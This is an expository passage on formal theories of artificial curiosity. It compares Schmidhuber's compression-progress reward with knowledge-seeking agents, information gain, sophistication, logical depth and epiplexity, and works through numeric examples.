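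Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets out the formal theory in an appendix. Let h be the history so far and p a compressor, meaning a program that reproduces h. The cost C(p, h) is, in the simplest case, the length of p in bits, including whatever p needs to correct its own mistakes. When the agent replaces an old compressor with a new one, its reward is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

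Schmidhuber's theory measures compression progress by comparing the old and new compressors on the same history. Suppose the agent's history grows from 10,000 to 11,000 bits while it is learning. The old compressor needed 6,000 bits for the shorter history and would need 7,000 for the longer one. The new compressor needs 6,500 for the longer one, a saving of 500 bits. If the agent compared 6,500 with 6,000 instead, it would seem to have got worse by 500 bits, because only the 6,500 includes the new data.

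The reward depends only on the difference in performance between two compressors the agent has, so calculating it does not require the length of the shortest program whose output begins with h, which is incomputable. If the agent's compressor is crude, the agent will miss some patterns and earn no reward for them.

The agent runs two processes in parallel, one of which improves the compressor. This process takes a copy of the history, measures how well the current compressor performs on it, and runs a learning algorithm that may produce a better one. It then measures the new compressor's performance on the same copy and issues the difference as a reward. This can take many time steps, and some of it may happen while the agent "sleeps".

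Meanwhile, the controller keeps choosing actions. It is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, so it learns from experience which actions lead to reward. Its reward is zero at every step when the other process has issued none. The controller's task is to gather data from which the improvement algorithm can learn, and it does no compression itself.

The formula applies to any compressor, learning algorithm and controller. A simple compressor might predict each observation from the previous one, while a more powerful one might be a recurrent neural network, which can use the whole history. The agent can earn reward by finding a new regularity in old data or by collecting new data and then learning to compress it.

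Program length ignores how long a program takes to run. Schmidhuber therefore gives a second cost function,

C(p, h) = length of p + log(running time of p),

with the logarithm to base 2. Saving one bit is then worth as much as halving the running time. Suppose one program is 500 bits long and runs for 2^30 steps, and another is 520 bits long and runs for 2^8 steps. Their costs are 530 and 528, so the longer program is better. Replacing the slow program with the fast one earns the agent 2 bits, although its description of the world has become longer.

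The agent has to keep its entire history, because every new compressor must reproduce it. Schmidhuber considers storing this much data realistic. He estimates that half of the brain's storage capacity could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the data rate of a film with reasonable resolution.

Measuring progress is harder than storing the data. Testing a compressor on the whole history takes time proportional to the history's length, so an agent that did this after every step would have made about 500 billion predictions by its millionth step. Schmidhuber suggests testing only occasionally. The systems built before 2006 used only recent data or recent changes in the predictor.

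### Three streams of 10,000 bits

Suppose an agent can watch three streams, each with ten blocks of 1,000 bits. The first contains only zeros, and the second contains fair coin flips. In the third, every second bit repeats the one before it, and a short program unknown to the agent generates the rest. The agent starts with a compressor that simply copies every bit, and tries to improve it after each block.

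After one block of zeros, the copied record takes 1,000 bits. The agent finds a 20-bit program that prints zeros forever and earns a reward of 980 bits. The same program already accounts for every later block, so there is nothing left to improve and the reward is zero from then on.

The coin flips take 1,000 bits per block to encode and never produce any reward. Chance can produce what looks like a pattern, but a two-part code mostly prevents the agent from being rewarded for finding one. If a block contains 520 heads, a compressor that assumes a 52% chance of heads saves about 1.2 bits. Specifying this bias as one of 32 possible values takes 5 bits, so the agent gains nothing by adopting it.

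Suppose the agent notices the repeated bits after the second block of the third stream. Its old record takes 2,000 bits. The new one needs 50 bits for the rule and 1,000 for the bits the rule does not predict, so the reward is 950. The next three blocks add 500 bits each to the record. After the fifth block, the agent finds a 250-bit program that generates the whole stream. This replaces a record of 2,550 bits, so the reward is 2,300.

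| After block | Zeros | Coin flips | Hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2,300 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total reward | 980 | 0 | 3,250 |
| Final cost of the record | 20 | 10,000 | 250 |

Shannon-KSA, which values surprisal, would prefer the coin flips to either of the other streams. Schmidhuber rejects surprisal as a measure of how interesting something is. In his theory, a dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring because neither can be compressed any further.

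Boredom is not immediate, however, because the controller has to learn what to expect from each stream. It may watch several blocks of coin flips before it stops choosing them, and several blocks of zeros before it learns that they no longer bring reward. Schmidhuber points out that a good controller has to predict when the reward from a source will decline, and that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are not guaranteed to do so.

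The third stream is a harder problem because it yields exactly as much reward as the coin flips during the third and fourth blocks. A controller that chooses streams only by recent reward may therefore abandon it just before the largest discovery. The reward is the same whether a stream has a pattern the agent has not yet found or no pattern to find.

An agent can learn from experience which kinds of source it is likely to learn from. In an example from Schmidhuber's 2010 review, an agent lives among red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. Each red box stops being interesting once the agent has learned its pattern, but the controller can learn to open another unopened red box, because the agent can predict from the colour whether a box contains a pattern or noise.

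The formula also gives a larger reward for a late discovery than for an early one. If the agent had found the 250-bit program after the first block, it would have earned 750 bits in total. If it had copied out all ten blocks before finding the program, it would have earned 9,750, because the same program would have replaced a longer record. Schmidhuber's framework allows the controller to decide when the compressor learns. Such a controller could earn more by delaying learning, unless the delay made it miss other rewards. Discounting future reward would limit this incentive, but Schmidhuber advises against discounting because it distorts the real rewards.

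### Beauty, art and the evidence

Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains much of human culture. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) defines an object's beauty by how briefly an observer can describe it, and its interest by how quickly that description is getting shorter. A song that someone has just heard ten times may therefore be beautiful but no longer interesting. A song in an unfamiliar style may be too irregular for the listener to learn anything from it. The most interesting song is somewhere in between, and which song that is changes as the listener learns.

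Schmidhuber makes similar claims about science and humour. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that compresses many observations of falling objects, so discovering it greatly improved compression. A joke connects familiar ideas so that the combination is easier to describe than its parts. He also recalls learning to juggle three balls as an adult and noticing in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress.

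These explanations depend heavily on the observer's compressor, which nobody can inspect. The theory implies that a listener who enjoys twelve-tone music is discovering regularities in it and that a listener who dislikes it is not. Schmidhuber regards this dependence on the observer as an advantage. Earlier theories of aesthetics looked for an ideal ratio of order to complexity in the object itself, so they could not explain why people disagree or why they tire of things. He also notes that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like it more, but this is weak support because they may have chosen to study it because they liked it.

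His visual evidence has a similar weakness. He drew a woman's face whose main features follow a simple grid, based on a square with each side divided into 16 parts. He reports that some people find the face beautiful. He found the design only after hundreds of failed attempts to match simple geometry to a pretty face. The drawing shows that an attractive face can have a short description, but it doesn't show that the short description makes the face attractive.

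Schmidhuber acknowledges that his examples are anecdotal. The most systematic evidence he cites is a 2005 study by Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti, who found that a measure they call Bayesian surprise predicts some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier models. Schmidhuber considers this measure formally identical to the 1995 reward. The study therefore supports the idea that information gain guides where people look, but it does not test whether people enjoy finding a shorter description.

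He proposes a more direct test in which people would learn to predict sequences of events with hidden patterns of varying complexity, and would rate how rewarding they found their own progress. If the theory is right, the ratings should be highest when predictions are improving fastest and fall to zero once predictions are perfect or have stopped improving.

A practical objection is that credit assignment, working out which past actions led to a reward, can be hard. Suppose the improvement algorithm works through a day's observations overnight and finds a pattern that saves 5,000 bits. By then the controller has taken thousands of actions, only a few of which may have produced the data containing the pattern. Schmidhuber admits that this may place a heavy burden on the controller. He suggests telling it when each evaluation begins, and points to reinforcement-learning methods that are optimal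 in theory, such as AIXI. But AIXI is incomputable, so it can serve only as a standard for the controllers that people can build.

The developmental roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues raised a different problem. If an agent measures progress by comparing its error on a situation just before and just after experiencing it, a random fluctuation can look like learning. They add that the comparison works only for learners that change slowly, because a system that memorises each example will appear to make progress on anything. Schmidhuber replies that the 1991 system was designed for noisy worlds, since random changes in its predictor cancel out over time. The later theory avoids the problem by testing the old and new compressors on the entire history. Anything a compressor memorises counts towards its own length, so memorising alone saves nothing. This second reply is stronger,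 but it relies on the full evaluation, which Schmidhuber's own working systems left out because it required too much computation.

Curiosity does not always help an agent with other goals. Schmidhuber argues for building it in because external rewards are often rare, and a better explanation of the past usually makes them easier to find. He accepts that one can always design a world where this fails. In a 1994 student project, Storck found that exploring helped an agent collect external reward sooner in one environment but slowed it down in another.

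## Are seeking complexity and rewarding compression the same thing?

Shannon-KSA gains utility when −log ξ(h), the code length of its history, increases, whereas Schmidhuber's agent gets a reward when the description of its history gets shorter. These goals look opposite, although both are meant to capture curiosity. Both also have roots at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Ring and Schmidhuber worked when Ring and Orseau proposed the knowledge-seeking agent.

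The two objectives conflict less than they seem to, because −log ξ(h) increases as the history gets longer, whereas compression progress compares two descriptions of the same history.

### One record, two changes

When new data arrive, a learner with a compressor adds them to its record, encoded with the compressor it already has. It may then find a better compressor and re-encode everything. So

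change in the record's length = cost of the new data under the old compressor − compression progress.

Adding this up over the learner's life gives

total cost at first sight = final length of the record + total compression progress.

The three streams of 10,000 bits from the previous section fit this equation. The zeros took 1,000 bits to encode at first, which is the final 20 bits plus 980 bits of progress. The hidden pattern took 3,500 bits, or 250 plus 3,250. The coin flips took 10,000 bits and still do. Schmidhuber's agent thus looks for data that take many bits to encode at first but few once it has learned to compress them.

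When an observation first appears, a good code uses about −log p bits to encode it, where p is the probability the learner gave it. This length is the observation's surprisal, so an agent that maximises surprisal doesn't distinguish between bits that it could later save and bits that it will always need.

### What the remaining bits describe

The bits that remain in the record also do two jobs. Some describe the environment, and the rest describe what happened by chance. For a Bayesian agent the two can be separated exactly. Let w(ν) be the weight of environment ν at the start and w(ν | h) its weight after the history h. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of w(ν | h)/w(ν) equals log ν(h) − log ξ(h). Averaging over the agent's new beliefs and rearranging gives

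−log ξ(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · log(w(ν | h)/w(ν)) + Σ w(ν | h) · (−log ν(h)).

The sum with the ratio is the information gained since the start. The other sum is the average number of bits needed to encode the observations if one already knew the environment. This equation holds for every history, whereas the split into information and noise that led to KL-KSA concerned expected values.

If every candidate environment is deterministic, there is no noise, and Leike notes that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents then coincide. So in this case, maximising the complexity of the history is the same task as maximising knowledge about the environment.

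Compression progress remains a separate quantity even there. For a learner whose record is a two-part code, the whole account reads

cost at first sight = compression progress + description of the environment + noise.

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time. The learner initially considers this bias and a fair coin equally likely, so one bit is enough to identify the right one. It stores 10,000 flips at one bit each before it notices the bias. An 80% coin has an entropy of 0.722 bits per flip, so a typical record then shrinks from 10,000 bits to about 7,220. The original 10,000 bits thus consist of 2,780 bits of compression progress, 1 bit about the environment and 7,219 bits of noise. Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for the 2,780 bits of progress, although it made that progress by learning only one bit about the coin.

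Schmidhuber remarks that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between old and new probabilities translates immediately into a number of saved bits. This is right if the probabilities are predictions. For example, the divergence of an 80% forecast from a 50% forecast is 0.278 bits, which is the average saving per coin flip. But KL-KSA uses the divergence between beliefs about which environment is true. That divergence is 1 bit however many flips there are, and it measures the information needed to identify the law rather than the bits saved by using it.

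The two objectives can therefore disagree even without noise. Imagine two machines that each print 10,000 bits, one with a 5,000-bit program and the other with a 300-bit program. An ideal knowledge seeker prefers the first, more complex machine, because it can learn about 5,000 bits from it and only about 300 from the second. Schmidhuber's agent prefers the second, because replacing a verbatim copy of the output with the program saves 9,700 bits there and only 5,000 on the first.

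### Thinking about old data

For the ideal Bayesian, compression progress is always zero. The mixture ξ is fixed before the first observation and already contains every program with its weight, and we assume the agent has worked out what each program would print. Updating its beliefs changes the agent's predictions, which are ratios of the form ξ(hao)/ξ(h), but doesn't change ξ(h) itself. Further thought therefore can't shorten the code length of the history h, and the agent can learn only by observing something new.

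Schmidhuber makes what he calls the natural assumption that the compressor is less powerful than Kolmogorov's, so that the agent can compute its reward. His theory also needs this assumption because an ideal compressor would leave little progress to reward. If the compressor always held the shortest program whose output begins with the history, that program would never get shorter as the history grew. Switching to a new program could then never save more bits than the latest observation had added, so the agent could make no large discoveries in old data. Faster computers would thus reduce the compression progress available to the agent, not bring it closer to the ideal agent's utility.

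Schmidhuber counts Einstein's general relativity as compression progress because it explained deviations from Newton's predictions. Astronomers had known about one of these, in the orbit of Mercury, since the 1850s. An ideal Bayesian would have had Einstein's theory among its candidates from the beginning and would have raised that theory's weight with each observation of Mercury. Einstein had to think for years about facts that were already on record. Schmidhuber's theory rewards that thinking, which an ideal knowledge seeker would not need.

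We can measure the difference using the digits of π, which Schmidhuber uses to show the limits of statistical learning. Suppose a 300-bit program prints the binary digits of π, and an agent receives 10,000 of them without being told what they are.

The first case is an ideal Bayesian that gives this program a probability of 2^(−300) and the remaining probability to a fair coin. Each of the first 300 digits has a surprisal of about one bit and doubles the odds of the program against the coin. The odds are even after 300 digits and 1,024 to 1 after 310. Later digits add almost no surprisal, so the total never exceeds 300 bits.

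The exact split between information and noise changes suddenly. After 290 digits, the agent has 0.3 bits of information and 289.7 bits of noise. After 310 digits, it has 299.7 bits of information and 0.3 bits of noise. The ideal agent therefore also has a moment of discovery. It saves nothing at that moment, but it begins to attribute to a law the digits it had attributed to chance.

The stream looks like random noise to a weak compressor that only counts how often short blocks of digits occur. The record grows to 10,000 bits and brings no reward. If the learner then searches through programs and finds the right one, the record shrinks to 300 bits and the learner receives a reward of 9,700 bits at once. This can happen while it is taking in no observations.

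Neither kind of agent has much reason to wait for this discovery. The Bayesian is nearly certain that it is watching a coin, so an information seeker with the same beliefs expects to learn almost nothing from the stream. Schmidhuber's controller sees no progress, so it gets bored. Shannon-KSA's attraction to noise, normally a weakness, helps here. With the same beliefs, it expects a full bit from every digit, so it would keep watching and find the rule after about 300 digits.

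### Information as a long-term value

In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) asked how an agent should act to increase its knowledge as quickly as possible. Their agent values information gain rather than surprise, despite the paper's title. It closely resembles KL-KSA, which was published two years later and considers a much larger set of candidates. They note in a footnote that measures from algorithmic information theory, such as compression distance, could also be used, but they chose probabilities because these make the analysis far simpler.

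In their setting, an unknown quantity Θ describes the environment. The agent has a prior belief about Θ and a rule that predicts observations for each possible value of Θ. That rule limits what the agent can learn. If Θ is a number and the predictions depend only on its sign, the agent can learn only the sign.

Planning with information requires adding up the gains from successive observations, as one adds up rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that this is legitimate in expectation. If h is a history, h′ a continuation of it and h″ a continuation of h′, then

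expected gain from h to h″ = gain from h to h′ + expected gain from h′ to h″,

where the expectation is taken at h′. The proof relies on the fact that an agent's present belief is the average of the beliefs it may hold later, each weighted by its probability. An agent that expected to become more confident of something on average ought to be more confident of it already.

After the observations have been made, the sum of the gains from each one can differ widely from the divergence between the learner's initial and final beliefs. Sun and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The learner was at first fairly confident that the outcomes were equally likely. The sum of its gains rose steadily, while the divergence of its current beliefs from its initial ones fluctuated, and the gap between the two grew large.

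The sum was smaller in that simulation because the samples moved the learner's beliefs far from its initial expectation in many small steps, and each gain measures only the distance from the step before. The gap is even wider with π, where the agent's final beliefs are 300 bits away from its initial ones but the gains from the individual digits add up to only about half a bit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent had given this course of events a probability of 2^(−300), so it hardly affects the expected value.

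The choice of starting point can even reverse the trend in information gain, also called Bayesian surprise. In one simulation in *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), a system over-exploited what it already knew, and its Bayesian surprise rose over time when measured cumulatively but fell when measured over a rolling window.

For planning, only the expected values matter. Sun and colleagues define the curiosity value of an action as the information the agent expects to gain over its next τ steps if it begins with that action and then continues as well as possible:

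q_τ(h, a) = g(h, a) + Σ p(o | h, a) · v_(τ−1)(hao).

Here g(h, a) is the information expected from the action itself, and v is the highest curiosity value available in the situation that follows. The sum runs over the possible observations. An action that reveals nothing itself can therefore be worth taking if it leads to a situation where the agent can learn something. Sun and colleagues prove that if an agent with a fixed lifespan always chooses the action with the highest curiosity value, it maximises the knowledge it can expect to have at the end.

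The calculation is rarely feasible, because each extra step of foresight multiplies the number of possible futures to examine by the number of actions times the number of observations. With 2 actions and 60 observations, looking ten steps ahead means examining about 6 × 10^20 futures.

If an agent has no fixed lifespan, the total information it can expect to gain may be infinite. For example, the information that T tosses of a coin give about its unknown bias grows with the logarithm of T, without limit. A discount, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a chance of having to leave the environment at each step, makes the total finite for the coin but not for every environment. They describe an endless row of slot machines in which machine n has n possible results, so the agent can learn more from later machines. If new machines become available fast enough, the expected information grows too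 fast for any discount to keep the total finite.

For a world with a finite number of states, Sun and colleagues offer a workable approximation. The agent estimates the probabilities of moving between states by counting. At every step it plans as if its estimates would never change and each action would keep yielding as much information as it does now. Dynamic programming, a standard method, finds such a plan quickly. The approximation ignores what the agent will learn along the way. If c is the number of observations behind the agent's least-tested action (including those its prior is equivalent to), the resulting error shrinks at least as fast as 1/c², while the values themselves shrink only like 1/c. The ratio of the approximate values to the true ones therefore tends to 1, provided that the agent can get from every state to every other.

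They tested this in a world of 60 states, where a corridor of 50 states connects two clusters of five. Transitions within each cluster are random, but the two available actions move the agent along the corridor deterministically. A typical run lasted 4,000 steps.

An agent that acted at random had trouble getting through the corridor. An agent that used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and treated each information gain as an ordinary reward never left its first cluster. It had learned everything about the entrance to the corridor in a few steps, so entering looked worthless. The planner and an agent that always took the action with the highest immediate expected gain both travelled between the clusters, but the planner gained information fastest, especially early on. Sun and colleagues show only one run, in a world where planning beyond a dull corridor is a clear advantage,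 so the experiment illustrates the theory but gives little evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

### Does one measure contain the others?

Fifteen years later, Schmidhuber returned to the comparison in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026). Information gain measures how much insight a learner has gained in terms of probability, learning progress in terms of performance on some objective, and compression progress in terms of description length. Herrmann and Schmidhuber judge that the three overlap considerably but that none completely contains another. Information gain usually leaves out the length of the model's own description. Learning progress does too, and its value depends on the chosen measure of error.

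They give no proof of this, but small examples support it. If a learner replaces a 5,000-bit model with a 3,000-bit model that makes the same predictions, it makes 2,000 bits of compression progress, but its error is unchanged and it has learned nothing new about the world. If a network memorises 1,000 random labels, its error on them falls to zero, but it needs about 1,000 bits to store them, so it has not compressed them.

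An agent can gain information even as its predictions get worse. If the coin's true chance of heads is 90% rather than 10%, but the first toss lands tails, the agent gains information while shifting its belief towards 10%.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber chose to analyse compression progress because it lets them use algorithmic information theory. They expect their results to largely carry over to the other measures. That seems reasonable when models are small compared with the data they explain, but less reasonable when much of the progress comes from shrinking the model.

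*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, is about agents built from language models. It is less strict about the measure and accepts prediction error, information gain or learning progress, as long as the agent chooses its actions by how much it expects its predictions to improve. It is stricter about what counts as learning. A language model in use is a fixed function from its context to a prediction. New observations change the context but not the function, and the paper does not count this as adapting the model.

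That distinction is hard to apply to the ideal Bayesian. The mixture ξ is also a fixed function of the history, yet its predictions improve as well as any computable predictor's, up to a constant. Conditioning a fixed function on new data can therefore amount to learning if the function is good enough. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether computation inside a language model's context could achieve something similar.

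### Five objectives and four sources

The table compares five objectives for streams of 10,000 bits. A 20-bit program prints the constant stream. Separate 300-bit programs print the stream with the learnable rule and the stream whose rule is too hard to find. The learner treats every stream as coin flips until it discovers a rule. It finds the 20-bit program after 1,000 bits and the learnable rule after 2,000, and it never finds the hard one.

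History complexity is −log ξ(h), calculated with the ideal mixture. The other rows use the learner's own predictions and beliefs. Information gain is the distance from the learner's first beliefs to its last, and prediction error is the average number of wrong guesses. All figures are approximate.

| Objective | Constant | Noise | Learnable rule | Rule too hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History complexity | 20 bits | 10,000 bits | 300 bits | 300 bits |
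| Surprisal | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Information gain | 20 bits | 0 | 300 bits | 0 |
| Prediction error | 500 errors | 5,000 errors | 1,000 errors | 5,000 errors |
| Compression progress | 980 bits | 0 | 1,700 bits | 0 |

The learnable rule is the best source only under information gain and compression progress. An experiment in *AIXIjs* confirms that surprisal and information gain differ on noise. Aslanides placed the agents on a grid next to a tile that emitted random observations, drawn from so many possibilities that each was rarer than anything else the agents expected to find. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stopped exploring and watched the tile, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored the grid.

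The learner cannot tell the hard rule from noise using any objective it can calculate, because both give the same figures. Only history complexity distinguishes the two streams, and no program can compute it. An agent that could compute it and tried to maximise it would still choose the noise.

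## Which kind of complexity tells structure from noise, and can it be foreseen?

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of a string's shortest description, which includes random details as well as regularities, so coin flips score as high as any string of the same length can. A curious agent needs a measure that counts only the regularities. It must also choose where to look before it has learned anything there, so it needs some way to predict the value of that measure.

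Three strings of a million bits each help to compare the candidates. The first contains only zeros, and the second records fair coin flips. The third is the output of a 300-bit program that runs for 2^60 (about 10^18) steps. Suppose that this third string looks like coin flips, that no shorter program prints it, and that any much faster program that prints it is far longer than 300 bits.

### Model, remainder and running time

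Of all the two-part codes for a string x, each a model H followed by what the model leaves open, the minimum description length principle selects the shortest:

length of H − log P(x | H),

where P(x | H) is the probability that the model gives to x. For the zeros, a short model leaves nothing open. For the coin flips, the best model is a fair coin, and the remainder takes a million bits. For the third string, the answer depends on the learner. One that can wait 10^18 steps uses the 300-bit program and needs no remainder, while one that cannot wait has to treat the string as coin flips.

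Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, is the complexity of the model alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the model of a string x as a finite set S of strings that has x as a typical member. x is typical if, given S, no description of x is more than c bits shorter than the log |S| bits needed to give its position in a list of the members. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among all such sets.

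The zeros and the coin flips both have low sophistication because each string is typical of a simple set. For the zeros, it is the set that contains only that string, and for the coin flips, it is the set of all strings of a million bits. Each set takes about 29 bits to describe, mostly for the number one million, plus a constant.

The third string's sophistication is much less than 300 bits, even though its law is 300 bits long. The string belongs to the set of all outputs of 300-bit programs that halt within 2^60 steps. Describing this set requires only the numbers 300 and 60, or about 25 bits plus a constant. The set has at most 2^300 members, and the string's position in a list of them cannot be compressed much, because otherwise the string would have a description shorter than 300 bits. So if c is a few dozen bits, the string is typical of the set, and nearly all of that law counts as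 accident.

Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988) instead measures time, as the number of steps a nearly shortest program takes to print the string. Strings of zeros and strings of coin flips are both shallow, because a program can write them out directly.

| Measure | Zeros | Coin flips | Long computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | 29 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 300 bits |
| Sophistication | 29 bits | 29 bits | 25 bits |
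| Logical depth | 10^6 steps | 10^6 steps | 10^18 steps |

All figures are approximate, and those in bits leave out constants.

Only depth distinguishes the third string from the others. But depth does not measure what a limited learner can learn from a string, because a learner that cannot run 10^18 steps sees only noise in the third one.

A further problem with sophistication is that nobody can prove that a particular string has a lot of it. Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system has a limit L, and that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. The same holds for sophistication, because a string with high sophistication also has high complexity. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models store terabytes. They add that the shortest programs for highly sophisticated strings have running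 times that grow faster than any computable function.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues therefore build the observer's limits into the definition. Let X be a random variable, usually a whole dataset, and let T be a time limit. Among the programs that can both calculate probabilities for X and draw samples of it within T, let P* be the one that minimises

length of P + expected value of −log P(X).

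The length of P* is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of X, and the second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy of X. Epiplexity is the model part of the best two-part code that the observer has time to use.

Zeros and coin flips both have an epiplexity of a few bits. The third string also has an epiplexity of a few bits for an observer that cannot run its program, but about 300 bits for an observer with slightly more than 2^60 steps. This observer cannot use the large set that kept the string's sophistication low, because working out the set's members would take far too long.

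Pseudorandom generators from cryptography are a harder test. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is small even when only fast programs are allowed, since the generator and the seed reproduce it quickly. But X covers all the strings the generator might produce, so P* cannot have one particular seed built in. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is almost its full length and its epiplexity is almost constant, so the output is noise to such observers.

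They also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The proof guarantees only that epiplexity grows in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, far more slowly than they estimate for some natural data.

Searching all programs is impossible, so epiplexity is estimated with neural networks. The cruder of two methods takes the number of bits needed to encode each training example when it is first shown to the network and subtracts the number needed under the final network. The sum of these differences is the area under the training curve above the final loss.

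This area is close to the total of Schmidhuber's compression rewards, and it can be much larger than the model. In the previous section's coin example, one bit specifies the right coin, but the area for the slow learner is about 2,780 bits, most of it because the learner took so long to notice the bias. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and does not guarantee the running time.

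Their stricter method trains a student network on samples drawn from a teacher network. The code length for each sample is roughly the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the teacher's predictions from the student's, and these lengths add up to the length of an actual code for the student. This method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long to run as the cruder one. The cruder estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

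### What the estimates show

One experiment uses elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Networks received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, and its data had little entropy or epiplexity. Rule 30's data had nearly maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and its data had a lot of epiplexity. The three rules are equally short programs, so plain complexity would hardly distinguish their effects.

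With rule 54, as computing power increased, a network that predicted the final row directly had to learn more kinds of pattern, so its epiplexity rose. Above a certain amount of computing power, a network that worked through the intermediate rows did better because it could apply the simple rule repeatedly, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon in natural data, where the short underlying program is usually out of reach.

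The order of the data also affects its epiplexity. In one experiment, networks were trained on chess games written with either the moves first or the final position first. In the second format, the network has to work out how the position could have arisen. These data were harder to predict and had more epiplexity, except at small budgets. After further training, the networks trained on the second format were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

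For natural data, the team compared web text, chess games and small images, using a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least; over 99% of the information in the images counted as random. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images does, but a ranking of three datasets is weak evidence that epiplexity explains the difference.

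They also reanalysed an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2025), who trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters and kept shifting the training data towards the sources on which the loss was falling fastest. These models did better on later tests than models trained on an ordinary sample, and their data had a higher estimated epiplexity. The higher estimate is expected, because the selection rule favours what the cruder method measures. The better test results are more informative, because they suggest that a rule close to Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for improvement can be useful at this scale.

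Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network learns will help with a particular task. Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn something from these crises as long as it has to discover the pattern. If the model receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data given that code can collapse.

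### Can an agent foresee its own progress?

An agent can measure epiplexity and compression progress only after it has learned. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a measure that helps an agent choose before learning, so they define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further effort. They then ask how well past progress predicts it.

The agent joins a new object to its compressed record and treats the two as one string x. The object may be noise, contain a regularity of its own, or reveal a regularity in what the agent had already stored. For each number of steps r, consider the shortest program that prints x within r steps. Its length falls as r grows, and a drop at a given r is a discovery that takes r steps of computation. For the output of the long computation, the length stays near a million bits until r reaches 2^60, then drops to 300.

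Herrmann and Schmidhuber count strings by the shape of this curve using a related curve based on two-part codes. The related curve gives the shortest total description of x for each limit on model complexity. It drops when a more complex model shortens the rest of the description by more bits than it adds, and the last drop marks the sophistication of x. Up to logarithmic errors, the two curves are the same if a model complexity of i bits is converted to BB(i) steps, where BB(i) is the Busy Beaver number, the longest running time of any i-bit program that halts.

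Suppose the agent has searched all models of up to t bits and found the last drop at m bits. The stagnation length is t − m. If n is the length of x, the probability of any further drop is

2^(−(t − m) + O(log n)).

The reason comes from counting strings. A string with a final complexity of k bits and its last drop at m bits has k − m bits of accident, so there are about 2^(k − m) such strings. If the agent's best description is 1,000 bits long and the last drop it has found is at 100 bits, about 2^900 strings have no further drop. Once the agent has searched up to 110 bits, only about 2^891 strings have another drop to come, because each extra bit of structure leaves one fewer bit to vary.

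This calculation uses the length prior, which gives every string of the same length the same probability. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also consider the universal prior and the speed prior, which penalises long running times as well as long programs. The table continues the example and leaves out the unspecified factors in their formulas.

| Stagnation length | Length prior | Universal prior | Speed prior |
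|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 6% | 98% | about 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.2% | 63% | about 0 |
| 20 bits | 0.0002% | 0.17% | about 0 |

By the simple rule, a further discovery should be 2^5, or 32, times less likely after 10 bits of stagnation than after 5. That is nearly right for the length prior in this example. Under the universal prior, the probability falls by only about a third, and the rule applies only after a longer stagnation. The logarithmic term is also a problem, because log n is about 20 for a string of a million bits, so the error in the exponent could be larger than the difference between 5 and 10 bits.

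The universal prior also predicts a larger next discovery. If there is another drop, the length prior predicts a saving of about 2 bits, while the universal prior predicts half the gap between the current description and t, which is 440 bits after 20 bits of stagnation in the example. Multiplying by the probability of a drop gives an expected progress of about 0.7 bits under the universal prior and four millionths of a bit under the length prior.

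In this theory, the size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, whereas many practical systems judge a task by the size of the latest improvement. A long stagnation does not prove that nothing is left to find, because for every possible shape of the curve there are strings that follow it closely, though they are rare under these priors.

### Busy Beaver time and real programs

The table gives stagnation lengths in bits. Going from 100 to 120 bits means going from BB(100) to BB(120) steps, and Busy Beaver numbers grow faster than any computable function. Even the 2^60 steps of the long computation correspond to only a few dozen bits on this scale. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that most of these running times are physically unrealisable, but defend the scale because it doesn't depend on the choice of machine. The scale also explains much of the speed prior's pessimism, since any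 later drop would need a vastly longer computation.

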